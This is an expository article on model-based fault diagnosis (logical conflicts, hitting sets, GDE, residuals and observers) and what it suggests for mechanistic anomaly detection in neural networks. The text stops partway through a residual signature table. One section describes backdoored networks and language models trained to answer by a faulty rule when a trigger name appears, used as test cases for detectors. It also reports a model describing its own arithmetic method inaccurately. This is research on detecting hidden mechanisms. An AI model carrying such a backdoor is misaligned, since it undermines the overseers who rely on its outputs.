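# Model-based diagnosis as a template for detecting anomalous mechanisms in AI systems

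## Background: fault diagnosis, neural networks and outputs produced for unusual reasons

Model-based diagnosis is a family of methods for finding faults in a system by comparing what the system does with what a model predicts. Engineers apply it to aircraft, nuclear and chemical plants, gas turbines, industrial robots and car engines. In their textbook *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (2020), Nyberg and Frisk date the first research reports to the early 1970s and note that diagnosis can take up more than half of the software that manages a car engine.

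Mechanistic anomaly detection is a newer problem from AI safety research. The goal is to tell whether a neural network produced an output by its normal internal process or by an unusual one, even when the output looks right. Like diagnosis, this requires some account of normal operation and a way to notice departures from it. But people design engines and heaters part by part, whereas an automatic training procedure produces the inner workings of a neural network.

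### A heater that does not warm the room

Suppose a system consists of an electric heater, a thermostat and a thermometer in a room. The system description is the reference model, which lists the parts, their connections and how each part behaves when it works. Here the thermostat switches the heater on whenever the air is below 20 °C, the heater warms the room by about two degrees an hour, and the thermometer shows the air temperature. At six in the morning the thermometer shows 14 °C, so by nine it should show about 20 °C. At nine it shows 15 °C. That reading is an observation, and the five-degree difference between it and the prediction is a discrepancy.

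The discrepancy is enough for detection, which means noticing that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. The heating element may have burnt out, the thermostat may not have closed the circuit, or the room may be warm and the thermometer wrong. Working out which of these happened is called isolation, and it usually takes another observation. If the heater is cold to the touch, the fault is probably in the heater or the thermostat. If it is hot and the room feels comfortable, the thermometer is more likely to be wrong.

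A fault is a departure of a part from the behaviour given in the system description. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), in its *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, distinguishes a fault from a failure, which is the permanent loss of a required function, and from a disturbance, which is an unknown input acting on the system. A heater that gives half its rated power has a fault, a heater with a burnt-out element has failed, and an open window is a disturbance. With the window open, every part can work as described and the thermometer will still show 15 °C, because the description left out the window. An alarm raised by that reading is a false alarm. A wrong figure in the model also causes false alarms, for instance if the heater manages two degrees an hour only in mild weather. The opposite error is a missed alarm, in which a fault occurs but no alarm follows.

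None of this required knowledge of how heaters or thermometers break. A fault model describes how a part behaves when it has failed in a particular way, such as "a thermometer with a flat battery stays at its last reading". Fault models help to narrow down which parts may have failed, but a model of the working parts is enough to detect a mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour.

Several explanations often fit the same observations. A diagnosis is a set of parts, possibly empty, whose failure would make the system description consistent with the observations. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp. The switch can stick open or closed, and the lamp can break. If someone sets the switch to open and the lamp is dark, five explanations are possible: no fault, a switch stuck open, a broken lamp, or a broken lamp together with a switch stuck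 in either position. If someone sets the switch to closed and the lamp lights, either everything works or the switch is stuck closed. If the switch is stuck closed, the lamp lights as it should, but it would stay lit if someone tried to turn it off.

Before engineers used models to detect faults, they set an alarm limit on each signal, or installed two or three sensors for the same quantity and compared the readings. Model-based diagnosis replaces the extra sensor with a calculation. Many production cars estimate the flow of air into the cylinders from the manifold pressure and the engine speed, using a lookup table, and compare the estimate with the reading of an air-flow sensor. A large difference means that one of the three sensors is faulty or that air is leaking somewhere in between. This method saves hardware but needs a good model, and Nyberg and Frisk consider the model's accuracy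 to be usually the main limit on how well such a system performs.

### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers built this field separately. In their introduction to the journal issue *Diagnosis of Complex Systems* (2004), Biswas, Cordier and colleagues described them as parallel communities that had their own terms and tools and, until shortly before, very little contact. Control engineers working on aircraft and industrial plants called their work FDI, for "fault detection and isolation". They describe a whole system with equations and compute residuals, which are numbers that are zero, apart from noise, when the system matches its model. Artificial intelligence researchers, who used logic rather than neural networks, called their work DX, short for "diagnosis". They describe a device such as a circuit part by part. When the description contradicts the observations, they look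 for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working.

To diagnose the cold room, a control engineer would subtract the predicted temperature from the measured one and check whether the five-degree difference is more than noise. A DX researcher would write down rules such as "if the heater is not abnormal and has current, it gives heat", and then work out which of the "not abnormal" assumptions to drop. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019), in *BRIDGE*, compare the two traditions concept by concept and find that, under certain assumptions, they arrive at the same diagnoses.

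### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which may represent the brightness of pixels or pieces of text. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers go through the same kind of step again with different weights. Each step is called a layer, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

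Training sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples, measures how bad the outputs are (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Developers choose the network's layout, the examples and the loss, but not the procedure the trained network uses to turn an input into an output.

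Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each token. Some of its layers contain attention heads, components that move information from one token's list to another's. Without them, the network could not use an earlier word to interpret a later one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This is different from a residual in diagnosis, which measures the mismatch between a system and its model and should be near zero when the system is working properly. The residual stream has no reason to be near zero, because it carries information between layers.

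Training can produce surprising mechanisms. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, another computes the last digit exactly, and the network combines the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, so its own account cannot replace examining the network.

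A "mechanism" here is the internal process by which a network turns an input into an output. Different mechanisms can give the same output. A model that answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state where Dallas lies may have memorised the question and answer together, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital. Anthropic's researchers found the two-step route. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer.

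Such studies do not provide a system description. On short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to interpret the result. The weights cannot serve as the reference either, because they determine exactly what the network computes for every input, including anything its developers would object to. A network therefore never departs from its own weights, and an account of what is normal has to come from another source.

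### The right output for an unusual reason

An image classifier can reach the label "airplane" by more than one route. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a network that responds both to the features of an airplane in ordinary pictures and to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained it to associate with airplanes. Comparing the label with the picture shows whether the label is correct, but not which route the network took. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a network reached by a mechanism other than its normal ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which set out the problem in 2022, describes the aim as determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines an anomaly more exactly as an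 input on which the network has a low loss, but for a different reason than the one that explains its low loss on average.

Since no system description exists, researchers define "normal" by example, using a trusted set of inputs on which they assume the network works by its normal mechanisms. In the set-up of Keenan and colleagues, the person defending the network has its weights and a trusted set, but knows nothing about its training method or data. The trusted set is a weaker reference than the heater's specification. IFAC defines a fault as a deviation from the "acceptable / usual / standard condition", and a heater's usual behaviour is also acceptable because the manufacturer designed it to be. Examples of a network at work show what is usual, but whether that is also acceptable depends on how well someone checked the examples.

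To test a detector, researchers need cases in which they know the mechanism was abnormal. They mostly use backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately trained into a network so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a topic. Keenan and colleagues give the reason for this choice, which is that nobody can reliably obtain networks that reason deceptively or abnormally in natural settings, whereas anyone can make a backdoor and know which inputs trigger it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds that a backdoor is a clean case of two different mechanisms producing one kind of output, and that even very small networks can have one. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", an earlier ARC problem.) The detector's task here is to recognise a triggering input when it receives one. Finding out whether a network has a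 backdoor without seeing any such input is a different task, which ARC expects to be far harder.

Backdoors are also artificial, as ARC concedes. Because someone added the second mechanism on purpose, it may be more distinct from the rest of the network than an anomaly that arose on its own. A detector should therefore at least work on backdoors, but success there is weaker evidence that it would catch the anomalies that safety researchers worry about most.

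A detector typically gives each case a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose three anomalous cases score 9, 7 and 4, and three normal ones score 5, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 6, the detector catches two of the anomalies and flags no normal cases. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three anomalies but also flags the normal case that scored 5, so the false alarm rate (the share of normal cases flagged) rises from zero to one third. Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. In the example, the anomalous case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. A high AUROC does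 not determine the false alarm rate at any particular threshold.

### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that differ from earlier ones, but it doesn't check whether the network processed them in an unusual way. A photograph of a bright pink aeroplane on a salt flat may resemble nothing in the training data, and the network may still recognise the wings and tail as it usually does. Conversely, a sentence that looks ordinary to any reader may contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

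In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. Their trusted set held only easy questions with Alice-like names, while the test set held hard questions with new names from both groups. A hard question from an unfamiliar Alice-like character is a new sort of input that the model should handle normally, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. A question from a Bob-like character looks just as ordinary, but the model answers it by the faulty rule, which on some questions happens to give the correct answer.

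In an earlier version of these data, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every abnormal one had the name Bob, so a detector could do well just by registering that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues suspected this and used sixteen names for each group instead. In a comparison using one standard detector on one of the models, the change made detection no easier on any task except modular addition, and much harder on many. Some of the earlier success had probably come from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than a difference in how the model reached its answer.

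## Logical diagnosis: from contradictions to suspect parts

Logical diagnosis starts by assuming that every part of a system works, derives what should happen, and compares this with what did happen. If the two contradict each other, at least one of the parts used in the derivation must have failed. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) developed this idea into a general theory for any system describable in a suitable logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that works out which parts of a circuit may have failed and proposes what to measure next.

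### System description, components and observations

Reiter defines a diagnosis problem as a triple (SD, COMPONENTS, OBS). SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences describing how the parts behave and how they are connected. COMPONENTS is a finite list of the parts that might fail. OBS is the set of observations, also written as logical sentences, such as "the output of adder A1 is 10".

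The sentences about behaviour use a predicate AB, where AB(c) means that part c is abnormal. For example, if m is a multiplier and ¬AB(m), meaning that m is not abnormal, then the output of m is the product of its two inputs. No rule gives the output of an abnormal multiplier, so it could be any number. Engineers can add fault models, but the basic theory works without them.

A set C of parts is a conflict if SD and OBS are inconsistent with assuming ¬AB(c) for every part c in C, which means the parts in C cannot all be working. A set Δ of parts is a diagnosis if SD and OBS are consistent with assuming that every part in Δ is abnormal and every other part is normal.

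By this definition "everything has failed" is usually a diagnosis, though a useless one. Reiter therefore adds a principle of parsimony, which is to suppose no more failures than necessary. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a diagnosis. This is not the same as having the fewest parts. A pair of parts can be a minimal diagnosis even when some other part could explain everything alone, as long as neither member of the pair could. (Reiter uses the word "diagnosis" only for minimal ones.)

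If the observations agree with the predictions, the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no part need have failed. If SD and OBS contradict each other even without assuming that any part works, no diagnosis exists, and the description or the observations must be wrong.

### A circuit with one wrong output

Both 1987 papers work through a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier (M1, M2 and M3) receives a 2 and a 3, so each should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so each adder should output 12. The measured outputs are 10 for A1 and 12 for A2.

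The first conflict comes directly from the wrong output. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would output 6 + 6 = 12. It outputs 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

The second conflict involves the output that looks right. If M1, M3, A1 and A2 all work, M1 outputs 6. Since A1 outputs 10, M2 must output 4, whether or not M2 works. M3 outputs 6, so A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10. But A2 outputs 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict. Although 12 is the value the designer intended, it helps establish the conflict because it is inconsistent with the 10 at the other output if these four components work.

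Both conflicts are minimal, since removing any part from either one blocks the derivation of a contradiction. The circuit has no other minimal conflicts.

### Why diagnoses are hitting sets

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Reiter's central theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

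To see why, suppose that some parts have failed and all the others work. The description places no restriction on the failed parts, so a contradiction can come only from the working ones, and it does exactly when they form a conflict. Adding parts to a conflict does not remove the contradiction, so any set that contains a conflict is itself a conflict. The working parts are therefore free of contradiction exactly when they contain no conflict, which means that the failed parts include at least one member of every conflict. So the diagnoses are the hitting sets of the conflicts, and the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets. Hitting the minimal conflicts is enough, because every other conflict contains one of them.

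In the circuit, M1 and A1 each belong to both conflicts, so {M1} and {A1} are diagnoses. A diagnosis without either of them must take M2 from the first conflict and then M3 or A2 from the second. This gives {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. It is easy to check that each of the four fits the measurements:

| Minimal diagnosis | A fault that would produce 10 and 12 |
|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 outputs 4 instead of 6 |
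| {A1} | A1 outputs 10 although both its inputs are 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 outputs 4, and A2 outputs 12 although its inputs add up to 10 |

Five parts can fail in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 27 of these include at least one part from each of the two conflicts. The four minimal diagnoses represent all 27, because every larger diagnosis contains one of them. If only one part can have failed, the task is even simpler because that part must belong to every conflict.

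Reiter also gave a procedure that finds hitting sets by building a tree, without listing all the conflicts first. The root is any one conflict, here {M1, M2, A1}, and each of its parts starts a branch. On the M1 branch, the procedure assumes M1 has failed and uses a theorem prover to look for a conflict among the remaining parts. There is none, so {M1} is a diagnosis, and {A1} is a diagnosis for the same reason. On the M2 branch, the prover finds the conflict {M1, M3, A1, A2}, so the branch splits again. Adding M3 or A2 gives the diagnoses {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Adding M1 or A1 gives a set that contains a smaller diagnosis, so the procedure drops it.

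Reiter's original algorithm had a mistake, though it did not affect the hitting-set theorem. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that the algorithm's shortcuts for trimming the tree could lose diagnoses when the prover returned conflicts that were not minimal. One shortcut closed a branch because another branch would lead to the same answer, and a second shortcut could then delete that other branch. Greiner and his colleagues replaced the tree with a graph in which several branches can lead to the same node, and proved that the new procedure finds every minimal diagnosis.

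### How GDE records assumptions

GDE finds conflicts by passing numbers through the circuit and storing each number with the parts that must work for it to be right. De Kleer had developed this bookkeeping method earlier, under the name assumption-based truth maintenance system. If GDE computes M1's output from its inputs, it stores "6, if M1 works". It can also reason backwards from A1's measured output of 10 and M2's predicted output of 6 to derive that M1 outputs 4, if M2 and A1 work.

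After the measurements of 10 and 12, GDE has these values for the three points inside the circuit:

| Point | Value | Sets of parts that would have to work |
|---|---|---|
| Output of M1 | 6 | {M1} |
| Output of M1 | 4 | {M2, A1} or {M3, A1, A2} |
| Output of M2 | 6 | {M2} or {M3, A2} |
| Output of M2 | 4 | {M1, A1} |
| Output of M3 | 6 | {M3} or {M2, A2} |
| Output of M3 | 8 | {M1, A1, A2} |

If assuming that two sets of parts work gives different values at the same point, at least one part in those sets must be faulty. M1's output is 6 if M1 works and 4 if M2 and A1 work, so {M1, M2, A1} is again a conflict. Combining {M1} with {M3, A1, A2} gives the other conflict, {M1, M3, A1, A2}.

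The records save a great deal of repeated work, because GDE never makes the same inference twice and stores only the smallest sets of parts that support each value. They also show in advance what a new measurement would prove. If M1's output were 4, M1 would certainly be faulty. If it were 6, {M2, A1} and {M3, A1, A2} would become conflicts, and a fault in M1 alone would no longer explain the measurements.

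### Choosing the next measurement

Four minimal diagnoses are too many for a repair, so GDE ranks them by probability. The user supplies each part's prior probability of failure, and GDE assumes that parts fail independently. If that probability is 1% for every part, the prior probability that only M1 has failed is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. For M2 and M3 alone, it is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.0001. Dividing by the total for all 27 remaining diagnoses, about 0.0201, gives 0.478 each for {M1} and {A1} and 0.005 each for {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Larger sets account for the remaining 3% or so. This calculation treats every remaining diagnosis as if it had predicted the measured values. De Kleer and Williams report that this shortcut rarely affects the number of measurements needed.

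The best next measurement is the one that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. GDE measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Measuring at a point either supports or eliminates each diagnosis that predicts a definite value there. For such diagnoses, the expected drop in uncertainty equals the entropy of the measurement's possible results, so GDE can calculate it from the current probabilities without working through each result.

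Take the output of M1 first. Every diagnosis in which M1 works predicts a 6, and together these have a probability of about 0.50. Nearly all the diagnoses in which M1 has failed predict a 4, and these have a probability of about 0.49, or roughly one half. The expected information is

−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit.

The output of M2 is much less useful. If either M1 or A1 is the only faulty part, M2 works and outputs 6, and almost all the probability lies there. A 4 would follow only if M1 and A1 both work, which has a probability of about 0.01. The expected information is

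−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits.

GDE's full formula also subtracts a term for diagnoses that predict no particular value, such as {M1, A1}, but this correction is small here. De Kleer and Williams report costs of 0.28 for M1's output and 0.94 for M2's, on a scale where 1 means that a measurement gives no information. Subtracting each cost from 1 and converting from natural logarithms to bits gives about the same values as above.

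This method looks only one measurement ahead. Planning the best sequence of measurements would mean examining every possible sequence of results, which de Kleer and Williams thought required far too much computation.

They then let GDE diagnose a circuit in which both M2 and A2 were faulty. M2 output 4 and A2 added 2 too many, so A2's output looked correct. GDE measured M1's output, found 6, and raised the probability of {A1} to 0.942, although A1 was working. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis reaches a probability of about 0.9, or later if a mistake would be serious. Stopping at 0.9 here would have meant replacing a good adder. GDE next measured M2's output and found 4, which proved that M2 and at least one other part were faulty. After it measured 6 at M3, {M2, A2} had a probability of 0.970.

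The ranking was reasonable, since double faults are rare when parts fail independently, but it was wrong in this case because two parts had failed.

A measurement can also rule out every previous minimal diagnosis. In Reiter's example, someone measures M2's output and finds 5, but the four minimal diagnoses all predicted either 6 or 4. The new minimal diagnoses are {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2}, {M2, M3, A1} and {M2, A1, A2}. Each was already among the 27 diagnoses, but was not minimal because it contained a smaller one. Reiter proved that crossing diagnoses off the original list is safe only if a single part has failed.

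### Computational cost

Searching through every possible set of failed parts is infeasible for large systems, because n parts have 2ⁿ such sets. *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* (Stern, Kalech and colleagues, 2012) considers a system of 1,000 parts whose smallest diagnosis has five members. A search that tries small sets first must rule out all of the about 41 billion sets of four before it finds that diagnosis.

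Working from conflicts avoids most of this search, but Stern and colleagues describe both finding the minimal conflicts and finding their minimal hitting sets as NP-hard. No method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding conflicts is hard because it requires checking whether logical sentences are consistent. No procedure can decide this for every case in first-order logic, which Reiter used for his main presentation, but one can for many systems, such as digital circuits.

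Given a list of conflicts, it is easy to find one minimal hitting set by starting with all the parts and removing, one at a time, any that the set doesn't need. It is hard to find a hitting set with the fewest possible parts, or to find several minimal ones. Rodler (2022) notes in *How should I compute my candidates?* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find two minimal diagnoses, even when the consistency checks are easy.

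The list of minimal diagnoses may also be too long to use. Suppose a system has ten minimal conflicts, each consisting of two parts that appear in no other conflict. A minimal diagnosis contains one part from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal diagnoses. With thirty such pairs, there would be more than a billion.

De Kleer and Williams expected ordinary circuits to be easier than the worst case because one, two or three faulty parts can usually explain the symptoms. Designers also limit how much the parts interact, so only a few combinations matter. In practice, they wrote, the work tended to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. GDE also saves time by looking for the most probable diagnoses first and ignoring those below a probability cut-off.

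Another way to save time is to examine only the relevant part of a system. *Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann, 2000) follows the connections from the observed signals and ignores any parts they do not reach. In an example with eleven logic gates, this left three to examine, two of which could have been the single faulty gate. The saving depends on sparse connections, because if almost every part affected every other, the relevant part would be nearly the whole system.

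Rodler compared about thirty algorithms published since 1987 and found that most of the faster ones lacked some other useful property. Some are not guaranteed to find every minimal diagnosis, so they can miss the real fault, which matters in aircraft or security software.

In *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) made 12,147 faulty circuits by putting between 1 and 50 faults into standard test circuits. Each came with 10 to 50 observations of wrong behaviour, and a single diagnosis had to explain all of them. The best method found a smallest possible diagnosis within 30 minutes for about 80% of the circuits. Its success rate fell from 87% with 10 observations to 76% with 50, because every observation adds another copy of the circuit's rules to satisfy.

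Orvalho and colleagues also applied the theory to faulty C programs, treating each statement as a part. A program's text, like a neural network's weights, is not enough to show that anything is wrong, so the reference for correct behaviour comes from tests that specify the right output for a given input. A conflict is a set of statements that cannot all stay as written if the program is to pass its tests. Their tool found a valid diagnosis for 70% of the student programs that simpler checks had not already caught, taking at most an hour on each.

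### What the method takes as given

The first requirement is a correct system description. De Kleer and Williams write that engineers troubleshooting a device presume that the model is right and that every mismatch comes from a faulty part. Suppose the designer meant A1 to subtract 2 from its sum, but the description left this out. An output of 10 would be correct, but the method would still list M1 and A1 as the most likely faults, because logic alone cannot distinguish a broken part from a working part that is described incorrectly.

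The list of parts and connections must also be complete. Reiter notes that his theory cannot handle a bridge fault, in which two wires that should be separate touch, because someone has to list in advance everything that might fail. Every listed part may be working when such a hidden interaction occurs, so the method finds a wrong set of parts or none. De Kleer and Williams allow "no short circuit here" to be an assumption that can fail, as a part can, but somebody still has to think of including it.

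GDE's ranking assumes that components fail independently. Suppose M2 and A2 share a power supply that fails 1% of the time, and both fail when it does. The prior probability of {M2, A2} would then be about 1% instead of 0.01%, about the same as that of {M1} or {A1}. The minimal diagnoses would stay the same, but their order could change, and so could the choice of the next measurement. De Kleer and Williams write that they could extend the method to dependent failures, but that this would take a great deal of data. GDE also assumes that measuring does not disturb the device and that faults do not come and go.

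Finally, logical diagnosis needs a visible symptom. De Kleer and Williams give the example of four inverters in a row, each turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If a 1 goes in and a 0 comes out, at least one inverter has failed, and measuring the midpoint should yield about 1 bit of information. If a 1 comes out, as it should, two faults may still be cancelling each other, but this is so unlikely to begin with that the same measurement should yield only about 0.003 bits. Choosing measurements by expected information therefore gives almost no reason to look inside a system whose outputs are correct.

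The multiplier circuit can fail in the same way. Suppose that M2 outputs 4 and both adders add 2 too many. Both adders then output 12, no conflict arises, and the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, although three of the five parts are faulty. Only measuring M2's output would reveal the fault. Mechanistic anomaly detection has to deal with such cases.

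## Residuals: measuring the gap between prediction and measurement

In logical diagnosis, a set of assumptions either contradicts the observations or does not. Control engineers mostly deal with speeds, pressures and temperatures, which vary continuously and never match a prediction exactly. They therefore compute residuals, which in a working system differ from zero only because of noise. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides the work into two stages, generating the residuals and then deciding which of them differ from zero by more than noise would explain.

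### Analytical redundancy

Analytical redundancy is the engineers' name for using a calculation in place of a duplicate sensor. The calculation relies on a relation that follows from the model and that the existing measurements must satisfy if every part works. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, give the example of a machine with a velocity sensor and an acceleration sensor. Let y1(k) and y2(k) be the two sensors' readings at step k, and let T be the time between steps, short enough that the acceleration hardly changes within it. The residual is

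r(k) = y1(k) − y1(k−1) − T · y2(k−1).

If the velocity was 20 m/s and the acceleration 3 m/s², the velocity should be 20.3 m/s a tenth of a second later. A reading of 20.8 m/s gives a residual of 0.5 m/s, so at least one of the two sensors is wrong.

An engineer can use this check without modelling the engine or air resistance, because the acceleration reading already includes the effects of thrust, drag and every other force.

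Such relations also help when two sensors of the same kind disagree, because the disagreement shows that one has failed but not which one. In a 1978 report for NASA, Deckert used relations among different kinds of sensors to find the failed one on an F-8, a test aircraft that a digital computer helped to fly. The technique worked on sensor failures in a flight simulator and on failures the researchers added to data from a test flight.

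### Eliminating the unknowns

Most models contain quantities that nobody measures. To obtain a residual, engineers combine the model's equations until only known inputs and measurements remain. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet use the example of a water tank that drains into a second tank below it. If x1 is the level in the upper tank and u is the inflow, the level changes at the rate

ẋ1 = a1u − a2√x1,

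where a1 and a2 are known constants. The sensor does not give the level itself but its square root, y1 = √x1. It follows that x1 = y1² and therefore that ẋ1 = 2y1ẏ1. Substituting both into the equation removes the unknown level and leaves the residual

r = 2y1ẏ1 − a1u + a2y1.

More complicated non-linear models can require far more algebra. *Diagnosability and detectability of multiple faults in nonlinear models* (Verdière and Orange, 2017) uses a computer algebra program for this step.

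For linear systems, a single recipe is enough. The model has the form

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k).

The state x is a list of internal quantities, u contains the known inputs and y the sensor readings. A, B, C and D are matrices, or tables of known numbers. An engineer collects the readings from several consecutive steps into one long list Y and the inputs into another list U. Substituting the first equation into the second again and again gives

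Y = Rx + QU,

where x is the state at the start of the period, and R and Q are matrices calculated from A, B, C and D. The engineer then looks for a row of weights w such that wR = 0. Multiplying by these weights cancels the unknown state:

r = w(Y − QU) = wRx = 0.

This equation is a parity relation. Suitable weights always exist if the period is long enough, because each extra step adds readings but no new unknowns. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, traces the idea to Potter and Suman, who used it in 1977 for readings taken at the same moment. Chow and Willsky extended it to readings taken at different moments.

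Engineers can eliminate an unknown disturbance in the same way as an unknown state. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (Eichler, Branlard and Timm, 2022) does this for an X-ray laser whose superconducting cavities accelerate electrons. In a quench, part of a cavity's wall stops superconducting and the accelerating field collapses. The laser's existing detector was triggered by a sudden drop in one measure of energy loss, but it also raised alarms when operators retuned a cavity, a burst of stray electrons drained the field, or a digital glitch corrupted the data. It switched off the power to the cavities in each of these cases.

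The model of a cavity contains an unknown called the detuning, the difference between the cavity's natural frequency and the frequency of the waves that drive it. Eichler and her colleagues solved two of the model's equations separately for the detuning, which gave two estimates based on known quantities, and used the difference between them as the residual. According to the model, a change in detuning alone shifts both estimates equally and leaves the residual at zero. In tests at the laser, different kinds of anomaly left different patterns in the residual, which could help operators distinguish a real quench from a false one.

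Cancelling a disturbance can also cancel the effect of the fault that the engineer wants to find. Nyberg therefore requires weights that cancel the state and the disturbances but not the fault's effect.

### Observers

The tank residual contains ẏ1, the rate at which a reading changes, and this is hard to measure. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), which deals with small power sources on the electricity grid, gives this difficulty as the reason for using an observer instead. An observer is a simulated copy of the system that receives the same inputs as the real one and uses the measurements to correct itself. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, give equations that amount to

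x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lr(k)

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k) − Du(k).

Here x̂ is the observer's estimate of the state, and the residual r is the actual reading minus the predicted one. The matrix L determines how strongly the residual corrects the next estimate. If the system matches the model, the error e = x − x̂ changes according to

e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k).

The engineer chooses L so that this error shrinks towards zero, whatever its starting value.

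Take a room that a working heater warms by two degrees an hour, and let L be 0.5. Each new prediction is then the previous one, plus 2, plus half the residual. If the room is at 14 °C but the observer starts from 10 °C, the hourly residuals are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so the bad starting value soon stops mattering. Now suppose that the observer starts from the correct temperature, but the heater gives only half its rated power and warms the room by one degree an hour:

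| Hour | Measured (°C) | Predicted (°C) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| 2 | 16 | 17.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 18.75 | −1.75 |

The residual approaches −2 and stays close to it for as long as the heater runs at half power.

A parity relation for the same room is y(k+1) − y(k) − 2 = 0. With the weak heater, its left-hand side is −1 every hour. Each hour, the observer adds half of its previous residual to this value, which gives residuals of −1, −1.5 and −1.75, as in the table. The observer therefore computes a parity relation and smooths it over time. Nyberg proved that every linear residual for a linear system consists of a parity relation and a filter. The engineer can choose any filter that is stable and uses no future readings.

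*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) gives formulas for building an observer directly from parity relations. The residual must also estimate the size of the fault, which requires stricter conditions than detection alone.

### Four sensors and two unknowns

A system without any dynamics shows how residuals identify a faulty part. Four sensors measure combinations of two unknown quantities, x1 and x2:

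y1 = x1, y2 = x2, y3 = x1 + x2, y4 = x1 − x2.

Replacing x1 and x2 with y1 and y2 in the last two equations gives two residuals. Their sum no longer contains y2, and their difference no longer contains y1:

r1 = y3 − y1 − y2

r2 = y4 − y1 + y2

r3 = r1 + r2 = y3 + y4 − 2y1

r4 = r1 − r2 = y3 − y4 − 2y2.

If x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, the correct readings are 5, 3, 8 and 2, and all four residuals are zero. Suppose that sensor 3 reads 1 too high and shows 9. The residuals become

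r1 = 9 − 5 − 3 = 1

r2 = 2 − 5 + 3 = 0

r3 = 9 + 2 − 10 = 1

r4 = 9 − 2 − 6 = 1.

Only r2 stays at zero, because it is the only residual that does not use y3.

A signature table lists which residuals each fault should affect. An entry of 1 means that the residual should be non-zero, and an entry of 0 means that the fault cannot change it:

| Residual | Sensor 1 faulty | Sensor 2 faulty | Sensor 3 faulty | Sensor 4 faulty |
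|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

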